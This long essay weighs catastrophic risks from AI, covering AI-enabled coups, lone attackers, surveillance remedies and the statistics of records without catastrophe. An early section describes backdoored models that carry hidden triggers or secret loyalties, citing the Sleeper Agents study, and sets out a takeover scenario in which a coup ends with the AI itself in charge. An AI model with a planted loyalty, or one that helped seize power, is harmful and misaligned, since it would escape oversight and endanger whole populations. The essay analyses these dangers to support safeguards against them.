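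*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three routes to such a takeover. In a military coup, the group subverts the existing armed forces. In "self-built hard power", a private group creates its own AI-controlled force. In "autocratisation", an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on the office. Autocratisation needs the fewest new machines, because the leader already has a police force and an army and can claim legitimate authority.

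Developers know how to train a model to have something like a secret loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly whenever a certain trigger appeared, and standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. The planted behaviour was much simpler than a plan to seize a country, but the experiment shows that ordinary tests can miss a hidden instruction.

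Copies of one model would also tend to make the same choice. A whole drone army may refuse a would-be dictator's illegal orders if the developer has trained the model to refuse them, but it would obey if somebody has given the model a secret loyalty to the dictator. How a few models are trained could then matter as much as the consciences of 100,000 soldiers do today.

Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. They also recommend that outside experts check models for secret loyalties, that several independent groups have access to the most powerful capabilities, and that armed forces buy AI from more than one developer. Whoever controls the training can undo the first measure, and the others help because they give more people a chance to notice.

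A ruler who relied on AI instead of human staff would have no one to check the AI and would have to trust that it was loyal. A coup carried out for a person could therefore end with the AI in charge.

### Whether rivals and institutions would stop it

Amodei ranks possible culprits by their access to AI, their existing political power and their history of repression. He places undemocratic countries that host large data centres between the democracies and the AI companies. These countries can't develop leading models, but they could seize the computers and run models on them. He puts the companies last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so building the tools of an autocracy would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. The ranking suits Amodei, who heads an American AI company that sells to democratic governments and wants to block chip sales to China, but it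 is reasonable if legal power and past conduct matter a lot.

Amodei also considers the objection that countries with nuclear weapons could threaten to retaliate against a conqueror. He replies that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and that a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never provide a clear moment to retaliate. The claim about submarines is speculative, and a conqueror would have to be very sure of it before risking a nuclear war. His point about gradual takeovers is stronger, because deterrence has never prevented a government from repressing its own people.

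Amodei thinks rivals could build their own drones and cyberdefences only with comparably powerful AI, so safety depends on nobody getting too far ahead. He thinks even a balance between states wouldn't be enough, because each state could still suppress its own citizens, who would have no AI to match the government's.

Institutions can also react quickly when a leader oversteps. Late one evening in December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Within about three hours, lawmakers had got in, some by climbing fences, and voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before morning. But many soldiers had moved slowly or avoided using force, and autonomous weapons would hold back like this only if somebody had designed them to. No president today has an army that can operate without people, so institutions still have time to write rules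 before such an army exists.

Competition between companies can weaken resistance as well as strengthen it. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes how Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. Other AI companies, notably OpenAI, quickly stepped forward. If only one company had been able to supply the AI, its refusal might have prevented those uses, but that company would also have had a dangerous amount of power.

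### People who have already held such power

An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. Officers confirm that the order comes from the president, but nobody has a legal veto over the decision. In principle they should refuse an illegal order, but they would have only minutes to decide whether it was illegal. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

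The question became practical the next year. As the Watergate scandal ended his presidency, Richard Nixon was drinking and, by several accounts, deeply depressed. He had reportedly told members of Congress that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later millions of people would be dead. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, later said he had told military commanders to check with him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before carrying out unusual orders from the White House. Schlesinger had no clear legal right to do this, and nobody knows whether the commanders would have followed his instruction. The only protection against an unstable president may have been an official willing to exceed his authority, and a fully automated launch system would have removed that protection.

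Fourteen US presidents have had the authority to use nuclear weapons since 1945, and only the first, Harry Truman, used them. That record is reassuring about presidents, but they differ from lone attackers. Voters and parties choose them after long public careers, advisers surround them, and a nuclear war could kill their families and destroy everything they have achieved.

The record of dictators is more worrying than that of lone attackers, the worst known of whom have killed a few hundred people. Hitler's regime murdered about six million Jews and millions of other civilians and prisoners, not counting the soldiers who died in the war he started. Historians' estimates of the deaths Stalin caused range from about 6 million to 20 million. Mao's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed 15 million to 45 million people, by most estimates.

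Relative to population, Pol Pot may be the most alarming example. Between 1975 and 1979 his regime killed or starved 1.5 to 2 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people, about a fifth to a quarter of the population. The same share of the world today would be at least 1.5 billion people, more than the 15 percent of humanity whose death Bostrom counts as the devastation of civilisation. Someone like Pol Pot with power over the whole world could therefore cause such a catastrophe without any new weapon.

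These rulers needed hundreds of thousands of helpers, and mostly got them. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a German police battalion whose commander offered to excuse men who didn't want to shoot the Jews of a Polish village. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at first. So people's ability to refuse, which would be lost if AI replaced them, might be a weaker safeguard than Amodei supposes. But regimes work hard to keep helpers loyal, and AI could spare them that effort.

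Mao probably didn't intend the famine. Local officials reported imaginary harvests because they were afraid to admit failure, and few people dared to contradict him. One person with enough power can cause an enormous disaster simply by being wrong. AI advisers might give a ruler better information, but a ruler who punishes bad news could have them trained to flatter.

The worst cases of one-person rule have been far deadlier than the worst lone attacks so far. But most dictators have killed far fewer people than these four, so the record doesn't show that one-person rule usually ends in mass death. The terror in the Soviet Union and China eased after Stalin and Mao died, which suggests that much may depend on a ruler's mortality. If a ruler's AI kept enforcing his policies after his death, that relief might not come.

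### Who controls the AI companies

A few people decide what each AI company's models will do and who may use them, though no AI company has an army. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the company will have five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale.

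A single special share will give Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and Lichtenberg reports that its trustees may not directly own the company's stock. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares and can do so without losing their votes. The special share loses its power only if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

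Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which makes it a weaker check on the founders than it looks. The trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. The arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who want quick profits at the expense of safety, but it also leaves investors with little power to act if the founders go wrong.

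This is still far from one-person rule. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that the seven founders own roughly equal stakes, so Dario Amodei presumably needs some of the others to agree with him, although one of them is his sister. By contrast, Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of the votes at Meta.

Holding the votes also doesn't guarantee control of a company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board couldn't run the company without them. Employees could use the same threat against a dangerous leader, as long as the company needs them. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. If the plan works, the company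 will need fewer people, and a threat to leave will have less effect.

The danger of a coup depends most on who can use the strongest models without anyone else knowing. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power in unaccountable ways. This promise would be more useful if outsiders could inspect the companies' usage records.

### Remedies for both dangers

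Most measures against lone attackers give somebody more power, and most measures against rulers give more people the means to attack. The table shows the likely effects of the main proposals.

| Remedy | Effect on lone attackers | Effect on would-be rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the strongest models | Arms many more of them | Makes it harder to get ahead of everyone |
| Restricting the strongest models to a few | Keeps them waiting until others catch up | Gives the few a lead |
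| Universal surveillance | Makes plots hard to hide | Makes opposition hard to organise |
| Strong global government | Leaves no country as a safe haven | Leaves no rival if somebody captures it |
| Shared control of the strongest AI | Does little against downloaded models | Requires others to agree |
| Developing defences first | Reduces the harm they can do | Makes conquest harder, but may also protect a ruler |

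Bostrom considers surveillance and global government the only general solution if some discovery makes mass destruction easy. His most extreme example is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to computers. AI scans the recordings for suspicious activity and alerts a "freedom officer", who can ask questions or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 percent of world GDP in total.

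Even a very accurate system would flag many innocent people. Bostrom guesses that about 8,000 people belong to the apocalyptic residual. If the AI flags all of them but also wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 each year, it will flag about eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for every dangerous one. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept locking up 100 innocent people for each real plotter. To stay within that ratio, the AI could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

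Bostrom concedes that such a system could help despots prevent rebellions and let an intolerant majority impose its views. A world government could become a single point of failure, with no other country left as an example of a better way. He presents the hypothesis as one reason to build these powers, without judging whether it outweighs the reasons against them. He also considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused until an emergency. But a ruler who wanted to take power would then already have the equipment, and would need few people to operate it because AI would do most of the watching.

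Restricting access has a milder version of the same problem, because it can give power to those who keep access. Bostrom suggests narrow limits, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and a small number of closely monitored companies that make DNA to order. These limits are attractive because a DNA company doesn't gain much power over anyone by refusing a dangerous order. Keeping a whole AI model from the public can give its owner far more power, since a general model can help with almost anything, including politics and war. A developer can let everyone use a hosted model while blocking dangerous requests. This helps few attackers and shares most of the benefits, but the developer still has the unrestricted model.

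LeCun's answer is Project Tapestry, which he supports. Institutions in many countries would together train one open model by sharing the results of training on their own data, but not the data itself. This could make countries less dependent on a few American and Chinese companies. But if the model became as strong as LeCun hopes, people who wanted to use it for an attack could download it like anyone else.

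Shared control is meant to prevent domination without giving everyone the technology. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described one form of it in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). The chips in the largest AI computers would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep working, and approval would apply to all such computers or none. No single body could turn off a rival's machines and leave its own running. But any one of them could shut them all down, which might be useful in an emergency and disastrous if a body used the threat for blackmail. The scheme also wouldn't affect an attacker running an older model on ordinary hardware.

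Buterin's main proposal in *My techno-optimism* (2023) is to speed up technologies that make defence easier, such as cleaner indoor air, better vaccines, secure software and local energy supplies. He argues that people stay freer where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. Since 2002, Bostrom has argued for a related principle, *differential technological development*, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom adds that this approach won't solve problems where defence remains much harder than attack.

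Defence-first development is the only remedy in the table that clearly helps against attackers without giving anyone much control over other people. Clean air protects a crowd from a pathogen whoever released it, and secure software is harder for both criminals and secret police to break into. But this approach also has drawbacks. Encryption that protects dissidents also hides terrorists, and a dictator with excellent defences is harder for foreign armies or rebels to remove. Defence-first development is also slow, so it may leave people exposed for a long time. During that time, governments would probably still restrict the most dangerous capabilities. They could limit the risk of domination by putting several independent groups in charge of the restrictions and setting an expiry date for each restriction.

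## What a record without catastrophe can show

The reply that no such catastrophe has happened is based on real evidence, some of which we can quantify. But we may learn almost nothing about one danger from a long record of another.

### A century of failed predictions

*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, makes the sceptics' case at length. Its author, Ben Landau-Taylor, dates popular fear of technological doom to the end of the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attacks from the air. The Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europe's people. By Landau-Taylor's estimate, roughly the same share died in the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets, and Europe recovered from both wars.

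Since then the public has feared worldwide fallout, nuclear winter, the mass famines that Paul Ehrlich forecast for the 1970s, the resource depletion and pollution described in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a planet too hot to live on, and now AI. The essay argues that these fears depend on an unjustified leap from "this could destroy civilisation in principle" to "it will happen soon". People lose interest in each one after 20 or 30 years, usually without anyone having refuted the theory behind it. Joy expected molecule-by-molecule manufacturing within 20 years, which fits this pattern well.

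Some of the alarms look less false than the essay suggests. The essay itself reports that most rich countries made industry clean up its pollution in the 1970s, so the forecasters may have been right about what would happen if nobody acted. It also treats nuclear winter as largely discredited, but a study published in 2022 estimated that one could kill 5 billion people.

*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees 2021) gives the view of Pinker, its co-author and a Harvard psychologist who has written two books on the decline of violence, poverty and disease, that pessimists look serious and responsible while optimists look naive. This adds a reason to expect too many warnings. One of his examples of a failed prophecy is the "Y2K bug", which some people expected to crash the world's computers on 1 January 2000. But companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software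 by then, so nobody knows how bad the bug would have been without the repairs.

In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) compares warnings about superintelligent AI with religious prophecy. In both, a godlike being will arrive, perhaps soon, and bring paradise if people have prepared and ruin if they haven't. Claims of this form have always been wrong, so Briggs gives them almost no weight. But the argument about lone attackers involves neither a godlike being nor a promise of paradise, so the comparison has little bearing on it. How much weight a warning about AI deserves also depends on what one compares AI with. For example, an Aztec in 1519 had good reason to distrust prophecies, but would have been wrong to ignore a report of armed strangers on the coast.

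Failed predictions are more evidence about forecasters than about the world. If people would warn of a catastrophe just as often whether or not one was coming, a new warning should neither raise nor lower our estimate of the danger. Landau-Taylor more or less accepts this. He concedes that technology's power to destroy keeps growing, writes that "surely we are closer today than in 1918", and wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits. His history is a good reason to demand a complete argument from anyone who predicts disaster, but it can't show that the argument is wrong.

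*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a reply to Briggs, relies instead on the *anthropic shadow*, the set of past catastrophes we can't see because they would have left no observers. Most of the catastrophes discussed here would leave survivors, so we can start by reading the record without correcting for this effect.

### What 81 clean years do to an estimate

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. To turn this into an estimate, treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of nuclear use. Before looking at the record, assume that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The chance of *n* clean years, meaning years without the event, is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Averaging *p* over all its possible values, with each value weighted by that chance, gives

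∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2).

After 81 years without nuclear use, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/83, or about 1.2 percent, that nuclear weapons will be used in the next year.

The *rule of three* gives an upper bound on the hazard instead of an average. The bound is the yearly hazard *p* at which *n* years without a catastrophe would have had only a 5 percent chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 81 years the bound is about 3.7 percent a year, and any steady hazard below that is reasonably compatible with the record.

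Both numbers imply a substantial risk over a lifetime. Under the uniform prior, the chance that *m* more years will pass without a nuclear attack is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). For the next 50 years that is 82/132, or 62 percent, which leaves a 38 percent chance of at least one attack. Repeating the 1.2 percent risk for 50 years would give about 45 percent, which is too high because each further year without an attack would be evidence of a lower annual risk.

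The starting date also makes the record look a little better, because the count begins just after atomic bombs destroyed two cities. With 1945 included, the record has one year of nuclear use in 82, and Laplace's rule gives 2/84, or 2.4 percent. One could fairly leave 1945 out, because the United States was then fighting a world war and no enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Laplace knew the limits of the rule, which he illustrated with the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days of recorded history, so the rule puts the chance that the sun won't rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) quotes his caveat that the odds of a sunrise would be "incomparably greater" for someone who understood what governs the days and seasons. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), many readers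 overlooked the caveat and rejected the rule as absurd. We also know more about nuclear weapons than the number of years without a catastrophe, but that knowledge is less reassuring than what astronomy tells us about the sunrise.

The prior matters a great deal. Before any evidence, a uniform prior gives the event a probability of one half in the first year, which is higher or lower than most people would choose. *A Natural Law of Succession* reports that critics have accused the rule of giving novel events both too much probability and too little. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) points out that a uniform prior also gives zero probability to an event never happening, however long the record without it. The table applies four priors to the same 81 years.

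| Assumption before seeing the record | Chance next year | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every hazard from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 1.2% | 38% |
| Jeffreys prior, which favours values near 0 and 100% | 0.6% | 21% |
| Each tenfold range from 0.001% to 10% is equally likely | 0.19% | 7% |
| An even chance that the event is impossible, otherwise the first row | 0.015% | 0.5% |

The highest and lowest answers for next year differ about 80-fold. The last row makes no sense for nuclear weapons, which have already destroyed two cities, but it is a reasonable starting point for a civilisation-ending plague that one person could make, since nobody knows whether that is possible. Two people who start with different assumptions can therefore look at the same clean record and still reasonably disagree about the danger.

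### Why four years of AI show so little

Comparing two specific annual hazards avoids some of the argument about priors. If the annual hazard is 1 percent, the chance of 81 years without a catastrophe is 0.99⁸¹, or about 44 percent. If it is 0.1 percent, the chance is about 92 percent. The record therefore multiplies the odds of the higher hazard relative to the lower one by 44/92, or about 0.48. Somebody who thought both equally likely in 1945 should now give the higher one a probability of about 32 percent.

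Widely used AI has a much shorter record, since ChatGPT came out only four years ago, in November 2022. Four years without a catastrophe multiply the odds of the higher hazard by 0.96, which lowers its probability only from 50 percent to 49. It would take about 330 such years to make the lower hazard 20 times as likely as the higher one. Four years can't rule out even a very large hazard. If a catastrophe had a 50 percent chance of happening each year, there would still be a one in 16 chance of four years without one.

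For most of those four years, the models would also have been little use to an attacker. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the models of mid-2025 gave beginners no clear advantage. For biological weapons, the relevant record may be about a year long, or may hardly have started. This counts against supporters as well as critics, because supporters can't claim that the world was lucky to survive AI that couldn't yet help much.

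A long quiet period can look like progress even when the risk has not changed. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) examines wars between 1823 and 2003, including the "long peace" after 1940, when only five large wars began in 64 years. Most simulated histories in which the chance of a large war stayed constant contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful. On the same assumption, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War within 100 years is about 43 percent. The world may have become more peaceful, but it would take many more quiet decades to show it.

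### When the danger is growing

All these calculations assume that the hazard stays the same, which people who worry about AI deny. The next table compares what four hazards would have meant for the past 81 years with what they imply for the next 30.

| Annual hazard | Chance of 81 clean years | Chance of catastrophe in the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 44% | 26% |
| Always 0.1% | 92% | 3% |
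| 0.1% now, after halving every 20 years | 63% | 2% |
| 0.1% now, doubling every five years | Over 99% | 35% |

The rising hazard fits the clean record best and is also the most dangerous. If it doubles every five years, a catastrophe was very unlikely in the past, but the hazard would reach 6.4 percent a year in 30 years. More clean years would be slow to expose the problem, because even ten years from now there would have been about a 98 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe.

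A record without catastrophe is consistent with a rising hazard, but it can't be evidence of one. A curve that stays near zero until today and then rises sharply fits the past equally well for any catastrophe that hasn't happened, however implausible. Anyone who claims the hazard is growing needs independent reasons, such as tests that show AI helping attackers more each year.

For lone attackers, the past record could quickly become less informative if many more people became capable of an attack. Suppose that 1,000 people were able to make a catastrophic weapon throughout the past 50 years and none used one. That makes 50,000 person-years without an attack. If AI made 100,000 people capable, they would add another 50,000 person-years in six months. By the rule of three, the old record is consistent with an annual chance of up to 3 in 50,000 per person, which for the larger group would mean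 up to about six attacks a year. The numbers are made up for illustration, and the bound is far too high to be a forecast. The same problem limits the check on Sotos's model.

### Small attacks and failed attempts

Failed and smaller attacks are usually more common than catastrophic ones. If lone attackers were becoming more dangerous, we would expect more of them to try, more to get partway, and more small attacks to succeed. Each of these happens often enough to show a trend long before a catastrophe occurs.

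Sceptics can make a good numerical argument from the small attacks. In recent decades, a person acting alone has killed at least 100 people roughly once every ten years. If the power law that Clauset and Young found for terrorist attacks also held for lone attackers, even at much higher death tolls, one would kill at least 100 million people about once every ten million years. But this estimate extends a pattern from guns, bombs and fires to attacks a million times as deadly, which would require weapons that work differently. Death tolls from fires, for example, are very little help in predicting how far a virus would spread.

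Small events show a rising hazard in computer crime, where lone operators with AI break into dozens of organisations, but not in biology. Pinker could list only two successful bioterror attacks: a cult in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning in 1984 and killed nobody, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. Neither START's records since 2011 nor Anthropic's September report includes a lone attacker with a contagious pathogen.

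The record of attempts is some of the best evidence the sceptics have, because it covers failures as well as successes. It is still weaker than the record of catastrophes, because everyone would notice a plague that killed millions, but nobody would count an attempt that failed unnoticed in someone's home. Fewer recorded attempts could mean fewer attempts or worse records. Governments could make this evidence more useful by investigating failed plots and publishing the findings, as air-safety agencies do with near misses.

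### Nuclear close calls

Nuclear weapons have the best-documented close calls. Simon Beard, who studied them at Cambridge, argues that people wrongly treat each one as a freak accident. Engineers once loaded a training tape into the American warning system, which then showed a Soviet attack that wasn't happening. Other close calls arose from real crises, such as those in Cuba in 1962 and between India and Pakistan in 1999. Beard thinks such incidents are a normal result of being able to do so much damage so quickly. But he also thinks any one incident is quite unlikely to turn into war, because people tend to stay calm.

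Historians disagree about how close the most famous cases came:

- In October 1962 American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. In the best-known account, the captain wanted to fire it and a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. That account relies mainly on one crew member's memory, and others who served in the same group of submarines have doubted it.
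- In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false. Many people credit him with preventing a nuclear war, but he had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might well have waited for ground radar to confirm the attack.
- Two months later NATO rehearsed a nuclear release in a command exercise called Able Archer. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the exercise may have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles has since argued that Soviet leaders didn't believe an attack was imminent.

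A close call should raise an estimate of nuclear risk because it shows that a dangerous situation can arise, and lower it because people or equipment stopped that one. The annual hazard is the number of dangerous incidents per year multiplied by the chance that each ends in nuclear use. If there have been 20 serious incidents since 1945, or about one every four years, a one-in-100 chance of nuclear use per incident gives a hazard of 0.25 percent a year, and a one-in-ten chance gives 2.5 percent. By the rule of three, 20 incidents without nuclear use exclude only escalation chances above about 15 percent, so the dispute over how close each case came matters more than the number of cases.

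Beard lists four published estimates of the annual probability of nuclear war. Martin Hellman put the chance that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at 0.02 to 0.5 percent. Anthony Barrett and colleagues gave a range of 0.001 to 7 percent for war between the United States and Russia. Carl Lundgren estimated more than 1 percent a year over the 66 years he studied, and a survey of experts gave about 0.05 percent for a nuclear war that might cause extinction. Beard concludes from these estimates "with some confidence" that the chance is around 0.1 percent and could be considerably higher.

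That confidence seems misplaced, because the four estimates cover different events and one of them spans a factor of 7,000. The record is evidence against only the highest estimates. If the chance of war between the two countries had been 7 percent a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, they would have had about a 1 in 270 chance of avoiding war until now. A chance of 1 percent a year is still quite compatible with the record.

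None of these incidents was a close call for humanity as a whole. A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* doubts that there have been many, or any, near misses for total extinction. The incidents also involved trained officers who mostly wanted to avoid a war. A lone attacker who wanted mass death would have no colleague like Arkhipov to object.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

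In 2002 Martin Rees predicted that a single case of "bioterror" or "bioerror" would kill or injure a million people within a six-month period beginning before 2021. "Bioerror" meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Pinker bet $400 against the prediction in 2017, with the winnings going to charity.

Pinker argued that an event so extreme and so specific is unlikely in any given period if it has never happened before. He also thought that few people want senseless destruction, that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a germ, and that mishaps, incompetence and informers tend to ruin complicated plots. Rees replied that one sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains, and that rare extreme events account for most of the total risk from biotechnology. He most feared a "deranged loner" with biological expertise who thought the world had too many people.

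Then COVID-19 killed millions. It was far worse than the event Rees had described, but the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had come from an animal, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees agreed to wait for better evidence.

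They later adopted a fixed test. Matt Ridley, a science writer who thinks a laboratory leak is likely, reports that Rees would win if at least two of 11 public health agencies said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Ridley complained that the test measured the agencies' willingness to speak. The list included China's health agency, which would never blame a Chinese laboratory, and a British agency that no longer existed. The two men had agreed to use a Metaculus forecasting question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which resolved to "No", so Pinker won.

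Pinker won the bet, but he wrote in *Betting men* (2024) that winning "does not resolve the scientific question". Both men leaned towards a laboratory leak, in which case Rees should have won. Pinker had told Ridley that he would put the probability of a leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards one.

*CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025) reported that the CIA had come to favour a laboratory origin, with low confidence. This couldn't have changed the result, because the CIA isn't a health agency and the news came after the deadline. Scientific advisers to the World Health Organization reached a different conclusion in June 2025. *COVID's origins* (University of Nebraska Medical Center) quotes 23 of them as saying that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that nobody can be certain without more information.

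So we don't know whether biotechnology has already caused an event like the one in the bet. If it hasn't in the 53 years since genetic engineering began in 1973, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/55, or 1.8 percent, for the next year. One such event would double that to 3.6 percent. Weighting the two figures by Pinker's probability of 0.6 that one has happened gives about 2.9 percent. COVID-19 may not be the only doubtful case. A flu strain that reappeared in 1977 was almost identical to one from the 1950s, and many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

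A leak in Wuhan would be evidence about accidents at well-equipped institutes, where teams of trained scientists work with dangerous viruses. It wouldn't show that one person could make such a virus at home. But it would weaken Pinker's point that this kind of event has never happened, and it would show that a catastrophe can happen without anyone wanting one.

### Which record bears on which danger

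The table lists each danger's record separately. The last column gives the highest constant hazard that would have left at least a 5 percent chance of a record without catastrophe. It uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), because the rule of three is inaccurate for short records.

| Danger | The record so far | Length | Highest plausible steady hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state using nuclear weapons in war | Clean since August 1945 | 81 years | 3.6% a year |
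| Anyone deliberately releasing an engineered plague that kills millions | Clean, as far as anyone knows | 53 years | 5.5% a year |
| A laboratory accident that kills millions | Disputed | 53 years | Depends on COVID-19 |
| A lone attacker causing a catastrophe with AI | Clean | 4 years | 53% a year |
| The same, counted from mid-2025 | Clean | About 18 months | 86% a year |
| A ruler causing mass death | Not clean | Over a century | No such bound |

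The four-year record alone doesn't rule out a 53 percent hazard from lone attackers with AI, though nobody seriously thinks the hazard is that high. We think it is much lower for other reasons, including the difficulty of laboratory work and the small number of people who want to kill millions. If AI removed the difficulty of laboratory work, four years without a catastrophe would be no reason to feel safe.

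The long nuclear record concerns states, whose leaders have cities to lose. It supports the view that deterrence and caution work on most governments, but it can't show that they would work on someone who didn't mind dying, because bombs are physically too hard to make for such people to have had one. The century of shootings, fires and bombings does concern lone attackers, and it is good evidence that ordinary tools don't let one person kill thousands, but almost none of those attackers had a weapon that spreads by itself.

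Sceptics can't point to a record without catastrophe for rulers, since Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot each caused more than a million deaths. That record may still understate the danger, because no ruler has yet controlled the whole world or had an army that could run without people. Anyone who thinks the past is the best guide to the future should probably worry more about a ruler with AI than about a lone attacker with it.

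## Whether survivors can learn from having survived

If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to look at the record. So anyone who estimates the risk of extinction will find that it hasn't happened yet, whether their world is safe or has just been lucky. Some conclude that we can learn nothing about how likely extinction is from having survived so far.

Estimates of future risk depend heavily on whether survival counts as evidence. Suppose the annual chance of extinction is either 10 percent or 1 percent, and that both seemed equally likely in 1945. Humanity had about a 1 in 5,100 chance of surviving the next 81 years at the higher rate and a 44 percent chance at the lower one, so ordinary updating makes the lower rate about 2,250 times as likely as the higher one. The chance of extinction in the next ten years is then just under 10 percent. If survival is not evidence about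 the rate, the two rates are still equally likely, and the chance is about 37 percent.

### Where the objection comes from

Max Tegmark, who later argued for the motion in the Munk Debate, made the objection with Nick Bostrom in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). They considered events that could destroy the whole planet, such as a collapse of empty space into a different state that spreads at the speed of light. They thought the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years gave a false sense of security about how rare such events are, because observers can exist only in places that have escaped them. Even if something sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still look back on an unbroken past.

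They tried to get around the problem by using the Earth's age. If sterilising events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck their region. The Earth formed rather late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, and from this they calculated that such events happen less than once in a billion years.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the effect its name and a simple model. A catastrophe happens in a given period with probability *P*, and humanity survives it with probability *Q*. The probability that survivors have such a catastrophe in their past is

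*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening (*P*) and we have a 10 percent chance of surviving it (*Q*), survivors would estimate its chance from their own history at 1 in 11, and the true chance is 5.5 times that. This ratio grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and his co-authors concluded that we should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly wipe us out. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) had already used the same model and numbers. In it, Ćirković pointed out that we could never find traces of a huge catastrophe from yesterday, even though one could happen tomorrow.

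The blog post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies the idea to predictions of doom. Anyone alive to check such a prediction will find that it failed, so "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job". This is true, but it doesn't support the preachers, because if survival isn't evidence either way, we are left with whatever estimate of the danger we had before looking at the record.

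### Thomas's volcano

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the record needs no correction. In his main example, Supervolcano, each generation on Earth consists of one person. Before each generation there is a chance *P* of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability *Q*. Jack lives after many generations, knows *Q*, and wants to estimate *P*. He works out from the rocks how often eruptions have happened. Thomas says Jack should expect *P* to be close to that frequency, just as someone who tosses a coin many times should expect the chance of heads to be close to the share of heads so far.

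Thomas accepts that there is a bias. Given that Jack's ancestors survived, they probably had fewer eruptions than expected from *P*, so the frequency of past eruptions alone understates the danger. But their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel exactly.

For example, using the 2010 paper's numbers, suppose *Q* is 10 percent and Jack finds one eruption in 11 generations. The table compares true rates of 1 in 2 and 1 in 11, the frequency he observed.

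| | If *P* is 1 in 2 | If *P* is 1 in 11 | Rate favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that life survives 11 generations | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
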